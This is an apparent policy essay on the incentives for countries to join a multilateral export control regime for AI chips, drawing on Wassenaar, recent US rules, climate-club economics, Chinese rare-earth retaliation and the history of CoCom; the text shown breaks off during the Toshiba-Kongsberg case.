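# What could draw countries into a multilateral export control regime for AI compute

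## What is an export control regime, and what is there to control in AI compute?

An export control is a rule that forbids firms from sending certain goods abroad without their government's permission. An export control regime is a group of governments that agree on which goods to control and how to license their export, and each government applies the rules through its own laws. Governments have run such groups since the late 1940s, first to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and later to slow the spread of nuclear, chemical and missile technology.

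As of December 2026, no formal multilateral regime covers AI compute, meaning the advanced chips on which developers train and run large AI models and the data centres that house them. The United States has its own controls, a few allies have national rules that partly match them, and some governments cooperate more loosely, for instance in Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. Creating a formal regime would require persuading countries to join even though each would give something up. What each country would give up depends on its role in the supply chain, which runs from chip design to the data centre.

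### Lists, licences and end users

Export controls start with a control list, in which each entry describes a product, a piece of software or a body of know-how and sets technical thresholds for it. Most entries that matter for AI cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. A firm whose product meets the thresholds must apply to its government for a licence before shipping it. Licensing officers then consider where the goods are going, what they will be used for, and who the end user is, meaning the organisation that will operate them, which may not be the buyer. US rules also cover re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers between owners within the same country.

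Licensing officers usually review applications under a preset policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant gives them strong reason to grant it. Under a presumption of approval, they grant it unless they have reason to refuse, and "case-by-case" review commits them to neither outcome. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 but which was never enforced, combined several of these approaches. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), 18 partner countries would have needed no licence for AI chips. Most other countries could have bought through approved data centres, with a presumption of approval and a cap on total computing power, while China, Russia and North Korea faced a presumption of denial. A government can also write a licence exception, which allows a controlled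 good to be exported without an individual licence if the sale meets stated conditions.

Some export controls apply to named organisations instead of products. Sellers need a licence to ship controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the US Entity List. The list covers only the organisations named on it, so a business can fall outside these controls when a listed firm sells it. In November 2020 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which was on the list, sold its Honor business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. US officials did not list Honor, and it resumed licensing technology from American firms.

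### What a regime adds to national controls

Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress, gives two reasons for countries to coordinate. A control works better if the buyer cannot get the same goods elsewhere, and it costs less at home if foreign competitors cannot take the lost sales. Since 1969, Congress has required presidents to consider whether a good is available from other sources before controlling it. In one example of the cost at home, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, cut its sales forecast for a single quarter by about $400 million after the United States tightened its rules in October 2022.

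The existing regime closest to the subject is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics and computers. Under its founding text, *Initial Elements* (1996), members put every item on the shared lists under national control, but each member decides for itself whether to allow a given sale. A member that refuses a sale notifies the others, who may still approve it. They need only give notice within 60 days if they approve essentially the same transaction within three years of the refusal. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American non-profit, points out that Wassenaar thus lacks the "no undercut" rule of CoCom, its Cold War predecessor. All decisions, including those on new list entries and new members, require consensus, and the members agreed not to direct the arrangement against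 any state or group of states. Russia has been a member since the founding, while the membership list on the Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page includes neither China nor Taiwan.

Consensus that includes Russia has become hard to reach. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a survey of 2025 by the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions to the Wassenaar list, after which a growing number of states and the EU adopted the blocked controls themselves. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) describes agreed changes for items such as lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, but does not mention chips. Yet in September 2026 the European Commission added advanced computing chips and several kinds of chipmaking equipment to the EU's own list, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU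 tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). That update combined formal regime decisions with extra commitments that EU states had accepted within Wassenaar, and the chip entries probably came from the latter. Experts still draft list entries in Vienna, but governments increasingly adopt binding controls through their own laws, which Russia cannot veto. SIPRI found no serious effort to dismantle the older regimes, which it took as a sign that many states still value them. Several proposals would nonetheless replace Wassenaar with a smaller body for sensitive technology.

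### American chip controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces US export rules, began requiring licences to sell China certain advanced chips and the equipment to make them. The controls already covered the A100 and H100 from Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Nvidia built slower versions for the Chinese market, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 the bureau rewrote its thresholds around a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which brought the slower versions under the controls too. Nvidia then designed the H20. In 2024 the bureau extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and tools for advanced packaging. The second Trump administration first required a licence for the H20, then in August 2025 approved its sale to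 China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. In November 2026 it tightened the controls again, with a rule on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese firms. The Congressional Research Service lists third-party computing, older chip technology and some tools among the things still open to China as of September 2025.

### From design to data centre

Design is the first step in making an AI chip, and American firms do most of it. Nvidia sold the large majority of AI chips outside China in 2025. AMD was a distant second, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. All four depend on electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out billions of transistors. Two American firms, Synopsys and Cadence, lead that market together with the German-owned Siemens EDA. Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend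 series.

Few chip designers own a factory. Most send their designs to a foundry, a plant that makes chips for other firms, and for the most advanced AI chips this is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC took about 70% of the world's foundry revenue in mid-2025, while Samsung of South Korea took well under 10% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, about 5%. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit.

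AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it, and SK Hynix had roughly 60% of sales in mid-2025. Some experts consider this memory the tightest bottleneck for Chinese AI chips, including Huawei's. Changxin Memory Technologies leads China's effort to catch up, and as of September 2025 it was not on the US Entity List and could still buy American chipmaking tools. SK Hynix and Samsung also run factories in China, so South Korea has a stake in the details of any export rule on chipmaking equipment.

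Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML of the Netherlands is the only firm that sells extreme ultraviolet machines, which the most advanced chips require. It has two Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, in the older deep ultraviolet machines. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with these older machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and more wasteful, so the United States, Japan and the Netherlands now control some of them too.

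Other tools deposit thin films, etch them away and measure the result. Three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and Tokyo Electron of Japan are strong here, but none has a monopoly like ASML's. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites 2022 remarks in which Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, listed alternatives to American deposition and measuring tools in Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore. Further up the supply chain, Japan is strong in specialised chemicals, and China has leverage over gallium, germanium and rare earth magnets. In July 2025 the United States dropped its licence requirements for chip design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnets to American firms.

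Data centres, the last stage of the supply chain, are less concentrated than the earlier stages. American cloud companies are the largest operators, but developers can build a data centre wherever there is electricity, money and a willing government, and they have been building large ones in the Gulf states and Southeast Asia.

Of the five places that matter most for making AI chips, the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but Taiwan, where the chips are fabricated, does not.

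### What one absentee can undo

Suppose a target country wants to buy a quantity D of some controlled good, and that suppliers outside the regime, together with the target's own industry, can provide a quantity S. The regime then deprives the target of D − S. If S is at least as large as D, the regime deprives the target of nothing, and its members only lose sales. The regime's effect therefore depends on how much outside suppliers can produce, and a single one with enough capacity can make the controls ineffective.

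Backfilling, in which one country's firms sell what another country's firms cannot, happened in chipmaking in the 1990s. When China launched Project 909 to build a domestic chip industry, Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it sensitive equipment while American regulators were still discussing whether to let their own companies do so. The think tank CSIS, which credits its trade specialist William Reinsch for this example, warned in 2022 that foreign toolmakers could have a similar effect more slowly by designing American parts out of their products to escape American rules. The United States counters this with the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology. The precedent applies well to deposition and measuring tools, which several countries make, but poorly to extreme ultraviolet lithography, where the Dutch government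 can cut off supply alone because no other country can replace Dutch sales.

S also grows over time, because the target can become its own supplier. Tao (2026) interviewed Chinese analysts for *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The analysts expected tighter American controls to partly limit access to advanced computing power, and demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to domestic chips. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but American critics of the controls make much the same argument.

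Countries that make no chips can also undo a control. A trader in a third country can buy chips lawfully and resell them. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that the US Commerce and Justice Departments have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024 as part of a wider inquiry into firms suspected of diverting chips to China. A Chinese developer can also use chips without importing them, by renting a data centre in Malaysia and training a model there over the internet.

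The American rule of November 2026 addresses both routes. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a licence for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, five countries outside Wassenaar that the bureau considers likely places for diversion. It also requires one, anywhere in the world, when the seller knows that the chips will serve a data centre giving "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit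 operations per second and so scores about 15,800, which puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s, a small fraction of what the largest training runs use. An operator that takes on Chinese customers above the threshold after the sale needs a licence at that point. Enforcing this requires knowing who is renting the machines, and the government of the country where the machines are located is best placed to find out.

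### Suppliers and importers

A regime for AI compute would therefore need two groups of countries, with different obligations. Supplier countries, whose firms make the chips, the tools or other inputs that are hard to replace, would have to adopt matching control lists, run their own licensing, and block some sales that their firms want to make. They would also have to keep their firms from taking over sales that another member has blocked. There are few supplier countries, and for some goods the regime would fail if even one stayed out.

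Importing countries buy AI chips but make neither the chips nor the tools used to produce them, so they have no initial exports to restrict. A regime would ask them to control re-exports, check who owns the companies placing orders, monitor how their data centres are used and perhaps admit foreign inspectors. There are many such countries, and none is indispensable as a customer, but chips or computing power can reach the target through any of them. The distinction between importing and producing countries is sometimes unclear. CSIS counts Singapore among the countries with significant chip design, packaging and manufacturing sectors, while the US government now treats it as a diversion risk.

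The United States already asks some of this of importing countries without offering them membership in a regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements. In the five countries it singled out, chips bound for companies headquartered in the United States need no licence if the exporter files reports. A Malaysian data centre operator has to wait for US approval that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need.

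## Why might a country refuse to join?

A government that receives an invitation to an export control regime has to compare what it would gain by accepting with what it would lose. One inequality, the participation condition, holds the whole comparison. Joining leaves a country at least as well off as staying out if

S + M + P ≥ C + R

### The five terms

S now stands for the additional security a country gains by joining, instead of outside supply. It excludes any security the country would get anyway from other members' controls. M is the value of the benefits that only members receive, such as the right to buy AI chips without individual licences. P is the penalty for staying out, such as a tariff. It belongs on the same side as the benefits because a country avoids it by joining.

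On the other side, C is the profit on lost sales plus the cost of compliance, which includes licensing officers, customs checks and lawyers. R is expected retaliation, which is the damage the target country could do multiplied by how much joining raises the probability that it retaliates.

Each term compares joining with staying out, so C is sometimes smaller than it looks. If the American foreign direct product rule already stops a Taiwanese firm from selling to China, Taiwan's government gives up nothing on those sales by joining.

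In an invented example, a supplier country would lose 2 in profits and spend 1 on compliance, so C = 3. It expects retaliation of R = 1 and values its own contribution to security at S = 1.5. By joining, it loses 4 and gains 1.5, which leaves a gap of 2.5 for M or P to fill. For a real supplier, lost sales would probably be the largest item, since Dutch, Japanese and Korean firms all earn a lot in China. An importing country has few sales to lose, but its S may be close to zero if its government does not see Chinese AI as a danger.

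### How the gap changes as others join

Suppose the same example now has three identical suppliers, each earning 2 by selling two units to the target. Outsiders can replace half of what members stop selling, and each country values every unit denied to the target at 1.5. R stays at 1. The table shows what each country faces when its turn comes.

| Order of joining | Profit given up | C | Further units denied | S | Gap (C + R − S) |
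|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

When the first country stops selling, the other two replace half of its sales, so the target loses only one unit and each outsider earns 2.5. The second country therefore gives up more by joining than the first did. If it joins anyway, the last supplier earns 4, twice what it earned before the regime existed, and has the most to lose by joining. But its decision also matters most, because no one is left to replace its sales. In this example the two effects cancel, and the last supplier is indifferent between joining and staying out.

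If the last supplier cared less about security and valued each denied unit at 0.25, its S would be 1 and its gap 5, double the gap the first joiner faced. A regime's founders should therefore worry most about a supplier with spare capacity and little fear of the target.

### Free riders and clubs

All three countries in the example would gain from a complete regime, which would cost each of them 4 and give each security worth 9. But none of them would join first. The first country to join would deny the target one unit, which is worth 1.5 to each of the three. Their combined benefit of 4.5 exceeds the cost of 4, but the first country would bear that whole cost and receive only 1.5 itself.

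A country might refuse to join because it could benefit from other countries' export controls without giving up its own sales. If the controls slow a hostile military, a neighbour that kept selling gets the same protection as one that stopped. Economists call this free-riding, and it is worst with public goods, which are benefits that nobody can be excluded from.

In 1965 the American economist James Buchanan published a theory of an easier case, the club good, which members share and can withhold from outsiders. William Nordhaus of Yale University built on this work in *Climate Clubs* (2015), which lists four conditions for a successful club: there is something to share, every member gains more than it contributes, members can exclude or penalise outsiders at little loss to themselves, and no member wants to leave. The security that export controls provide fails the third condition, because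 members cannot withhold it from outsiders. To turn the regime into a club, its founders would have to add a benefit that they can withhold from outsiders or a penalty that they can impose on them.

No court or police force can make a country keep a treaty. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore develops a theory of treaties that hold only if each party finds it worthwhile to stay. Barrett's later article, *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, separates compliance from participation. A country that dislikes its obligations can lawfully withdraw, so a threat that only punishes cheating by members achieves little, but a threat strong enough to keep countries from leaving will also deter smaller breaches.

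Punishment usually hurts the countries that carry it out, and large punishments hurt them most. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest where it would bring the largest gains, because the temptation to free-ride is then strong and only an implausibly severe threat would overcome it. Negotiators may settle for a treaty that everyone signs because it demands little. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which lets each member decide which sales to allow, looks like an example.

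The number of countries that can cooperate without outside enforcement depends on the problem. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that even three countries can be too many for some problems, while 200 can cooperate on others. In the standard climate models, where members try to capture all the gains from cooperating, stable groups rarely have more than three members. Five places matter most for making AI chips, which is more than three but far fewer than the roughly 190 countries in a climate treaty.

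Of Barrett's cases, the most useful for thinking about export controls is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members threatened to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. The threat was credible because members had their own reasons to block that trade. As they cut production, factories outside would otherwise have taken over their business, a problem called "trade leakage". The closest equivalent in export controls is backfilling, in which an outsider's firms take orders that members' firms lose. This gives those members a commercial motive to punish the outsider as well as a security one.

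### A climate club with a tariff

Nordhaus used a model of 15 countries and regions to test how strong a penalty for staying out would have to be. Members of his climate club agree to a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Each region joins if joining raises its own national income, after accounting for climate damage, the cost of cutting emissions and the effects of tariffs.

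Nordhaus used a computer to find which sets of members would last under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. The computer starts with one set of members and picks a random group of regions. It switches the members in that group to nonmembers and the nonmembers to members, and keeps the change if every region in the group gains. It repeats this until it finds no group that would gain by switching.

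One of his examples illustrates the participation condition. In it, the carbon price is $25 a ton, the tariff is 4%, and the other rich countries have joined. Membership would cost the United States an extra $11.6 billion a year in emission cuts (C) and spare it an extra $3.4 billion in climate damage (S). Without a tariff, joining would leave the country $8.2 billion a year worse off, so it would stay out. With the tariff, joining would also let it avoid $15.6 billion in losses (P) and gain $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders (M). R is zero by assumption. The United States would then be $44.1 billion a year better off as a member.

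In the model, no region joined at any carbon price without a tariff on outsiders. At $25 a ton, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target, while the tariff costs an outsider no more than before. Export controls probably share this pattern. A small inducement might persuade a government to stop selling a few top chips to China, but a ban on whole classes of chipmaking tools, with their spare parts and servicing, would require a far larger one.

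### Where export controls differ

Nordhaus's model depends on tariffs that benefit the country imposing them. He estimates that a 1% American tariff on Chinese goods would raise US national income by 0.1% and lower China's by 0.018%. If a regime instead punished outsiders by refusing to sell them chips, its members' firms would lose sales, so outsiders might expect it to give in. A tariff would avoid that problem, but current trade law may not allow tariffs for this purpose. Nordhaus wanted to amend that law only for climate change.

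He also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Hagen and Schneider's *Boon or Bane?* drops this assumption and finds that if outsiders can impose tariffs of their own, penalties break up small coalitions and hold together only those that are already large. In a summary of their work, Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable to a climate club that relies on trade sanctions. To get around this size requirement, *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson, 2024) proposes that a small core take on heavy obligations and use tariffs to demand a fraction of them from everyone else, set just low enough to avoid a trade war. With the United States and the EU as the core, this design achieves 32% of the ideal emission cuts in Iverson's model, compared with 9% for an ordinary club of the two. The supply chain for AI compute lends itself to a similar division, with strict rules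 for the few suppliers and lighter ones for the many importers.

Even these models omit the retaliation that matters most for chips, which is the target's retaliation against countries for joining. Outsiders retaliate against a climate club because its members penalise them, but in an export control regime R can be large even if the regime penalises nobody. The target can also try to keep outsiders from joining by offering them orders, investment or minerals.

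Nearly every country loses something from climate change, so one that stays out of a climate treaty is usually free-riding. A country that stays out of an export control regime for AI compute may simply not share its goal, because governments disagree about whether Chinese access to compute threatens them at all. Barrett considers sanctions acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in the goal, and notes that the Montreal Protocol paid developing countries' compliance costs partly to make its threats fair. On this reasoning, an importing country that sees no danger in Chinese AI has a claim to payment, while an ally that is worried but does nothing does not.

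Payments between members can cause disputes over how to divide the gains. Nordhaus gives the example of three countries that share a gain of 300 equally, until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Any other division could be overturned in the same way, so he left payments between members out of his model. Governments would have less to fight over if the regime's benefits followed fixed rules, with the same licence terms for every member, than if each member's share were negotiated.

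The theory therefore does not establish how large a penalty a regime for AI compute would need. A 2% tariff was enough to make joining worthwhile in a model with no retaliation, a modest goal and a penalty that paid for itself, but an AI compute regime might meet none of these conditions.

### What Chinese retaliation has cost

China has built its own export controls on minerals that chipmakers, carmakers and arms manufacturers need. Triolo attributes this largely to US chip controls in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, an Asia Society essay critical of American policy. In 2024 China banned most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began to require licences to export seven of the 17 rare earth metals, and magnets made from them, to any country. China dominates the difficult work of separating and purifying rare earths. It greatly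 widened its rare earth controls in October 2025, then suspended the new measures after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump.

The effect on prices has been extreme. *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (王, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, cites figures from the price agency Argus for yttrium oxide, which toolmakers use to coat parts inside chip-etching machines. In November 2026 a tonne cost about $1.15 million in Europe, about 125 times the Chinese price of $9,144. Gallium cost 12 times as much outside China as inside it. Chinese exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. Japan bought some elsewhere, but its total imports still fell by about 70%. Japan's imports of dysprosium, which goes into heat-resistant magnets, also collapsed. According to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral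 imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026), Japan imported 13 tonnes in the first half of the year and received none from China in four of the six months.

The damage to industry is harder to measure, but so far it looks smaller than you would expect from the prices. Buying the missing 869 tonnes of yttrium oxide at the European price would cost Japan about $1 billion, if that much were for sale. Two North American coating firms paused part of their production, and one large American company was losing hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue a month because it lacked Chinese licences. But the Japanese memory maker Kioxia reported no effect on its output, and Japan's industry minister denied that supplies were about to run out. Large manufacturers hold stocks, but these would not protect them indefinitely.

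These figures show how much harm China can do, but R also depends on whether joining a chip regime would provoke China, and the evidence on that is mixed. China effectively halted yttrium exports to Japan in November 2025 as relations worsened, according to *FT* (Наумова, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. By then, Japan had controlled exports of chipmaking tools for more than two years. In July 2026, China barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, a day after the EU put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on its Russia sanctions list. *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026), an analysis by the Shanghai metals data firm SMM, describes this as a reciprocal countermeasure. A country that stays out of a chip regime may therefore still face Chinese restrictions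 over another dispute, and that part of the risk is not a reason to refuse to join.

In October 2026, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry offered to keep easing rare earth export licences for Europe and hoped that Europe would in turn help resolve dual-use licence cases for Chinese organisations (Global Times, *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses*, 2026). A European government that adopted stricter chip controls would have less to offer in that exchange.

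As of early December 2026, China's restrictions are partly on hold. China has extended its pause on the October 2025 measures until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States is suspended until 27 January, except for American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The April 2025 licensing system remains in force. The earlier suspensions lasted a year and the latest ones two months, so governments now have to plan for the possibility that China could resume its retaliation at short notice.

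The threat of retaliation (R) will probably fall as other suppliers open, but slowly. An American company delivered its first yttrium oxide in November 2026, and the Australian producer Lynas plans to begin making it in Malaysia in 2028. Until then, the threat to a country depends largely on its size and on whether other countries act with it. Japan asked Washington to take up its case with Beijing, and Dutch officials have pressed for EU-wide controls so that the Netherlands is not the only target. A regime that protected its members against retaliation would lower R directly.

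### Sovereignty and politics at home

Nordhaus acknowledges that his model leaves out partisan, ideological and short-sighted motives, which matter a good deal in export control. A member would let other governments influence what its firms may sell, and might have to share licensing data or admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. European governments have been reluctant to be seen as simply following Washington's lead. A government in Southeast Asia that wants good relations with both China and the United States would find membership awkward even if it had no economic cost.

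The losses also fall on people who can organise. If a toolmaker loses its Chinese customers, its managers, workers and home region know exactly what they have lost, while the security gain is uncertain and spread across the population. Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington’s Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, add that chip firms fund research from current revenue, so lost sales today can mean weaker products later. They also compare China with the Soviet Union, the target of the Cold War controls. China is far more important to the trade of America's allies, and many of them feel less directly threatened by it. In the participation condition, C is therefore higher than it was then and S is lower.

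American policy has made it harder for other governments to justify joining. A Dutch or Korean minister who asks a national champion to give up Chinese orders has to explain why Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China.

Money may not settle objections of this kind, and some governments would refuse foreign inspectors no matter how much they were paid. But the wording of a regime can make it easier to accept. The Wassenaar Arrangement is not officially aimed at any country, so governments could join it without publicly taking sides.

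## What kept countries in CoCom, the Cold War export control body?

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began work in 1949 and closed in March 1994. Unlike the Wassenaar Arrangement, it targeted specific countries: the Soviet Union, its Eastern European allies and communist China. Its members avoided taking sides in public by keeping the committee secret. All nine countries that had agreed on common lists by January 1950 were still members in 1991, along with eight that had joined since.

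American aid, and the threat to withdraw it, helped keep countries in CoCom in the early 1950s. Members also had little trade with the Soviet bloc to lose, and most of them feared the Soviet Union for reasons of their own.

### A secret committee in Paris

CoCom was never based on a treaty. As Casey describes, Britain and France took the lead in negotiating the first control lists with other European governments after learning of Soviet progress towards an atomic bomb. American officials wanted the two countries to lead because they expected other Europeans to cooperate more readily that way. Delegates then met regularly in Paris, and each government wrote the committee's decisions into its own law. The committee had no formal means of punishing a government that failed to do so.

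CoCom kept three lists, for munitions, nuclear goods and industrial goods. The industrial list, which covered dual-use items, took up most of the committee's attention. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of American export controls, members reviewed all three lists in full every four years. They made every decision by consensus, meaning that no member objected, so any one government could block a new entry or keep an old one on the list.

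CoCom members embargoed the most sensitive industrial goods by default. A government whose firm wanted to sell such goods to the Soviet bloc had to request a "general exception", which any other member could veto. Members promised to look favourably on some sales of less sensitive goods to suitable buyers, and left other goods entirely to national licensing offices. Other members noticed that the United States both requested the most exceptions and vetoed the most.

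Members never published the control lists, and they kept even the committee's existence secret until 1953, when the US government disclosed it to answer complaints in Congress that NATO allies were not doing their part. Secrecy helped governments that could not have defended a public agreement at home, and it let them deny involvement if Moscow threatened to retaliate. In the participation condition, secrecy lowered R and the political part of C, and it required very little.

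### What members received

Aid was by far the largest sum involved. In a letter to Congress reproduced by the Truman Library (1952), President Truman put American grants and credits to Western Europe since the war at $25.8 billion. Britain had received $6.4 billion in economic aid, France $4.5 billion and Italy $2.4 billion. But Washington gave this money to rebuild Europe and arm NATO, and would have wanted to do both even without export controls. Aid gave a government a reason to participate in CoCom only if that government believed it would lose the money by staying out.

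Members also learned what the others were refusing to sell. Casey cites the political scientist Michael Mastanduno, who argues that this let each government judge whether its own sacrifice made strategic sense. A government that gave up an order had less reason to fear that another member would quietly take it. This reassurance mattered much more to governments that wanted the embargo to work than to free riders.

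Access to American technology mattered most in CoCom's early years, when the United States was the leading supplier of many goods and the only supplier of some. The United States required licences for many sales even to friendly countries, so easier licensing was a valuable privilege. The other members rarely restricted sales of dual-use goods outside the Soviet bloc, so they had few controls to relax. The United States was also slow to ease licensing for members. In June 1990, less than four years before CoCom closed, its general licence covering nearly all controlled dual-use trade among members was still a draft.

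The exceptions procedure may have done more than easier licensing to keep members in CoCom, because it could allow the sales a government cared about most. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) report in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that exceptions grew to thousands a year in the 1970s, when relations between the blocs improved. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. As Washington asked for more exceptions, so did its partners, and each exception weakened the embargo.

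### The threat to cut off aid

Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act, in August 1951, and Truman signed it that October (U.S. Congress, 1951). The act required the United States to end all military, economic and financial aid to any country that knowingly let strategic goods go to the Soviet bloc. If the goods were arms or atomic materials, the president had to end the aid. For oil, transport equipment and goods for making weapons, he could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security, but he had to give Congress his reasons and review the decision every quarter.

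When Congress attached an earlier version of the Battle Act to an urgent spending bill, Truman called it "seriously defective" in a June 1951 statement (Truman Library, 1951). Once the Act was in force, he used its exceptions to continue aid to the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark after they had let $3.3 million of listed goods go east, including a tanker for the Soviet Union. In December 1952 he did the same for Britain, France and Italy, which had shipped another $2.5 million of goods such as ball bearings and rolling mill equipment. All these shipments fulfilled contracts that predated the embargo lists.

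Truman wrote that cutting off aid would risk a $25 billion investment in Western defence over $2.5 million of goods that had already been shipped. It would also push the Europeans to trade more with the East. This reasoning would have applied to almost any breach. Time magazine reported that Eisenhower also chose not to cut off aid when five allies shipped about $6 million of strategic goods. Both cases fit Barrett's argument that large punishments hurt the country that carries them out.

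Historians disagree about whether the threat to withhold aid kept countries in line, which it could have done without being carried out. *Economic Statecraft during the Cold War*, a history of the negotiations, holds that European countries reluctantly imposed bans similar to the US ones because they had to do so to keep their Marshall Plan aid. The first attempt at a full study of the embargo was Gunnar Adler-Karlsson's *Western Economic Warfare* (1968). Milward (2002), in *The Economic Cold War*, a review of a later book, calls that title exaggerated. The US government insisted in 1953 that the controls rested on voluntary agreement, though it had obvious reasons to say so.

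Truman's letter contains some evidence for each side. After Washington asked the Europeans to freeze the remaining old contracts, they cancelled about a quarter of them, which suggests that pressure had a limited effect. But Britain had introduced its controls before the United States did. Casey attributes the broad embargo of the early 1950s to the Korean War and the Soviet atomic bomb, and by the middle of the decade the Europeans had persuaded the committee to shorten the lists. The threat probably sped up some decisions, but it cannot explain why members stayed for another three decades after most had stopped depending on American aid.

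### Members' treatment without membership

By the 1980s, newly industrialising countries could make many of the goods on CoCom's lists. Members had to either stop controlling those goods or persuade the new producers to control them too. Neutral European countries such as Switzerland and Sweden also had advanced industries but would not join a committee directed against the Soviet Union.

Section 5(k) of the U.S. Congress's *Export Administration Act of 1979*, as later amended, offered such countries a bargain. If a country agreed to export restrictions "comparable in practice" to CoCom's, the US Commerce Department had to treat exports to it like exports to a member. CoCom set out what a comparable system needed:

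- import certificates and proof of delivery
- control over re-exports of goods from CoCom countries
- control over the country's own exports of listed goods
- cooperation with checks before licensing and after shipment
- help with enforcement, including in free-trade zones

American officials granted the benefits in stages, as each country put these measures in place. The National Academies counted nine benefits and recorded when each country received them.

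| Country | First benefit | Benefits held by December 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | 8 |
| Sweden | July 1987 | 3 |
| Finland | August 1987 | 8 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | 2 |
| Austria | December 1987 | 4 |

South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989, and the country was due to receive its first two benefits in late 1990. No country outside CoCom received the ninth benefit, the draft licence for trade among members.

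Five countries accepted the offer within 18 months, a good record given how little the United States had to give up. It is harder to tell how much of this was due to the offer, because the European neutrals had been under American pressure since the early 1950s and had already gone along with much of the embargo. The National Academies thought that only five of the nine benefits were worth much. One of the other four, a general licence for less sensitive goods, became almost redundant in 1988, when Congress extended similar treatment to friendly countries whether or not they cooperated. This weakened the licence as an incentive to cooperate.

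The offer also came only from the United States. CoCom as a whole gave cooperating countries no economic benefits, and the National Academies found "no real penalty for noncooperation". Some members were reluctant even to open negotiations because they disliked asking a third country to control re-exports on their behalf. The United States returned to this approach in 2022, when it waived new licence requirements for countries that adopted similar controls on Russia.

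### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers than any earlier Soviet ones. Investigators found that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned firm, had breached CoCom's rules by selling the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which went to a shipyard in Leningrad.

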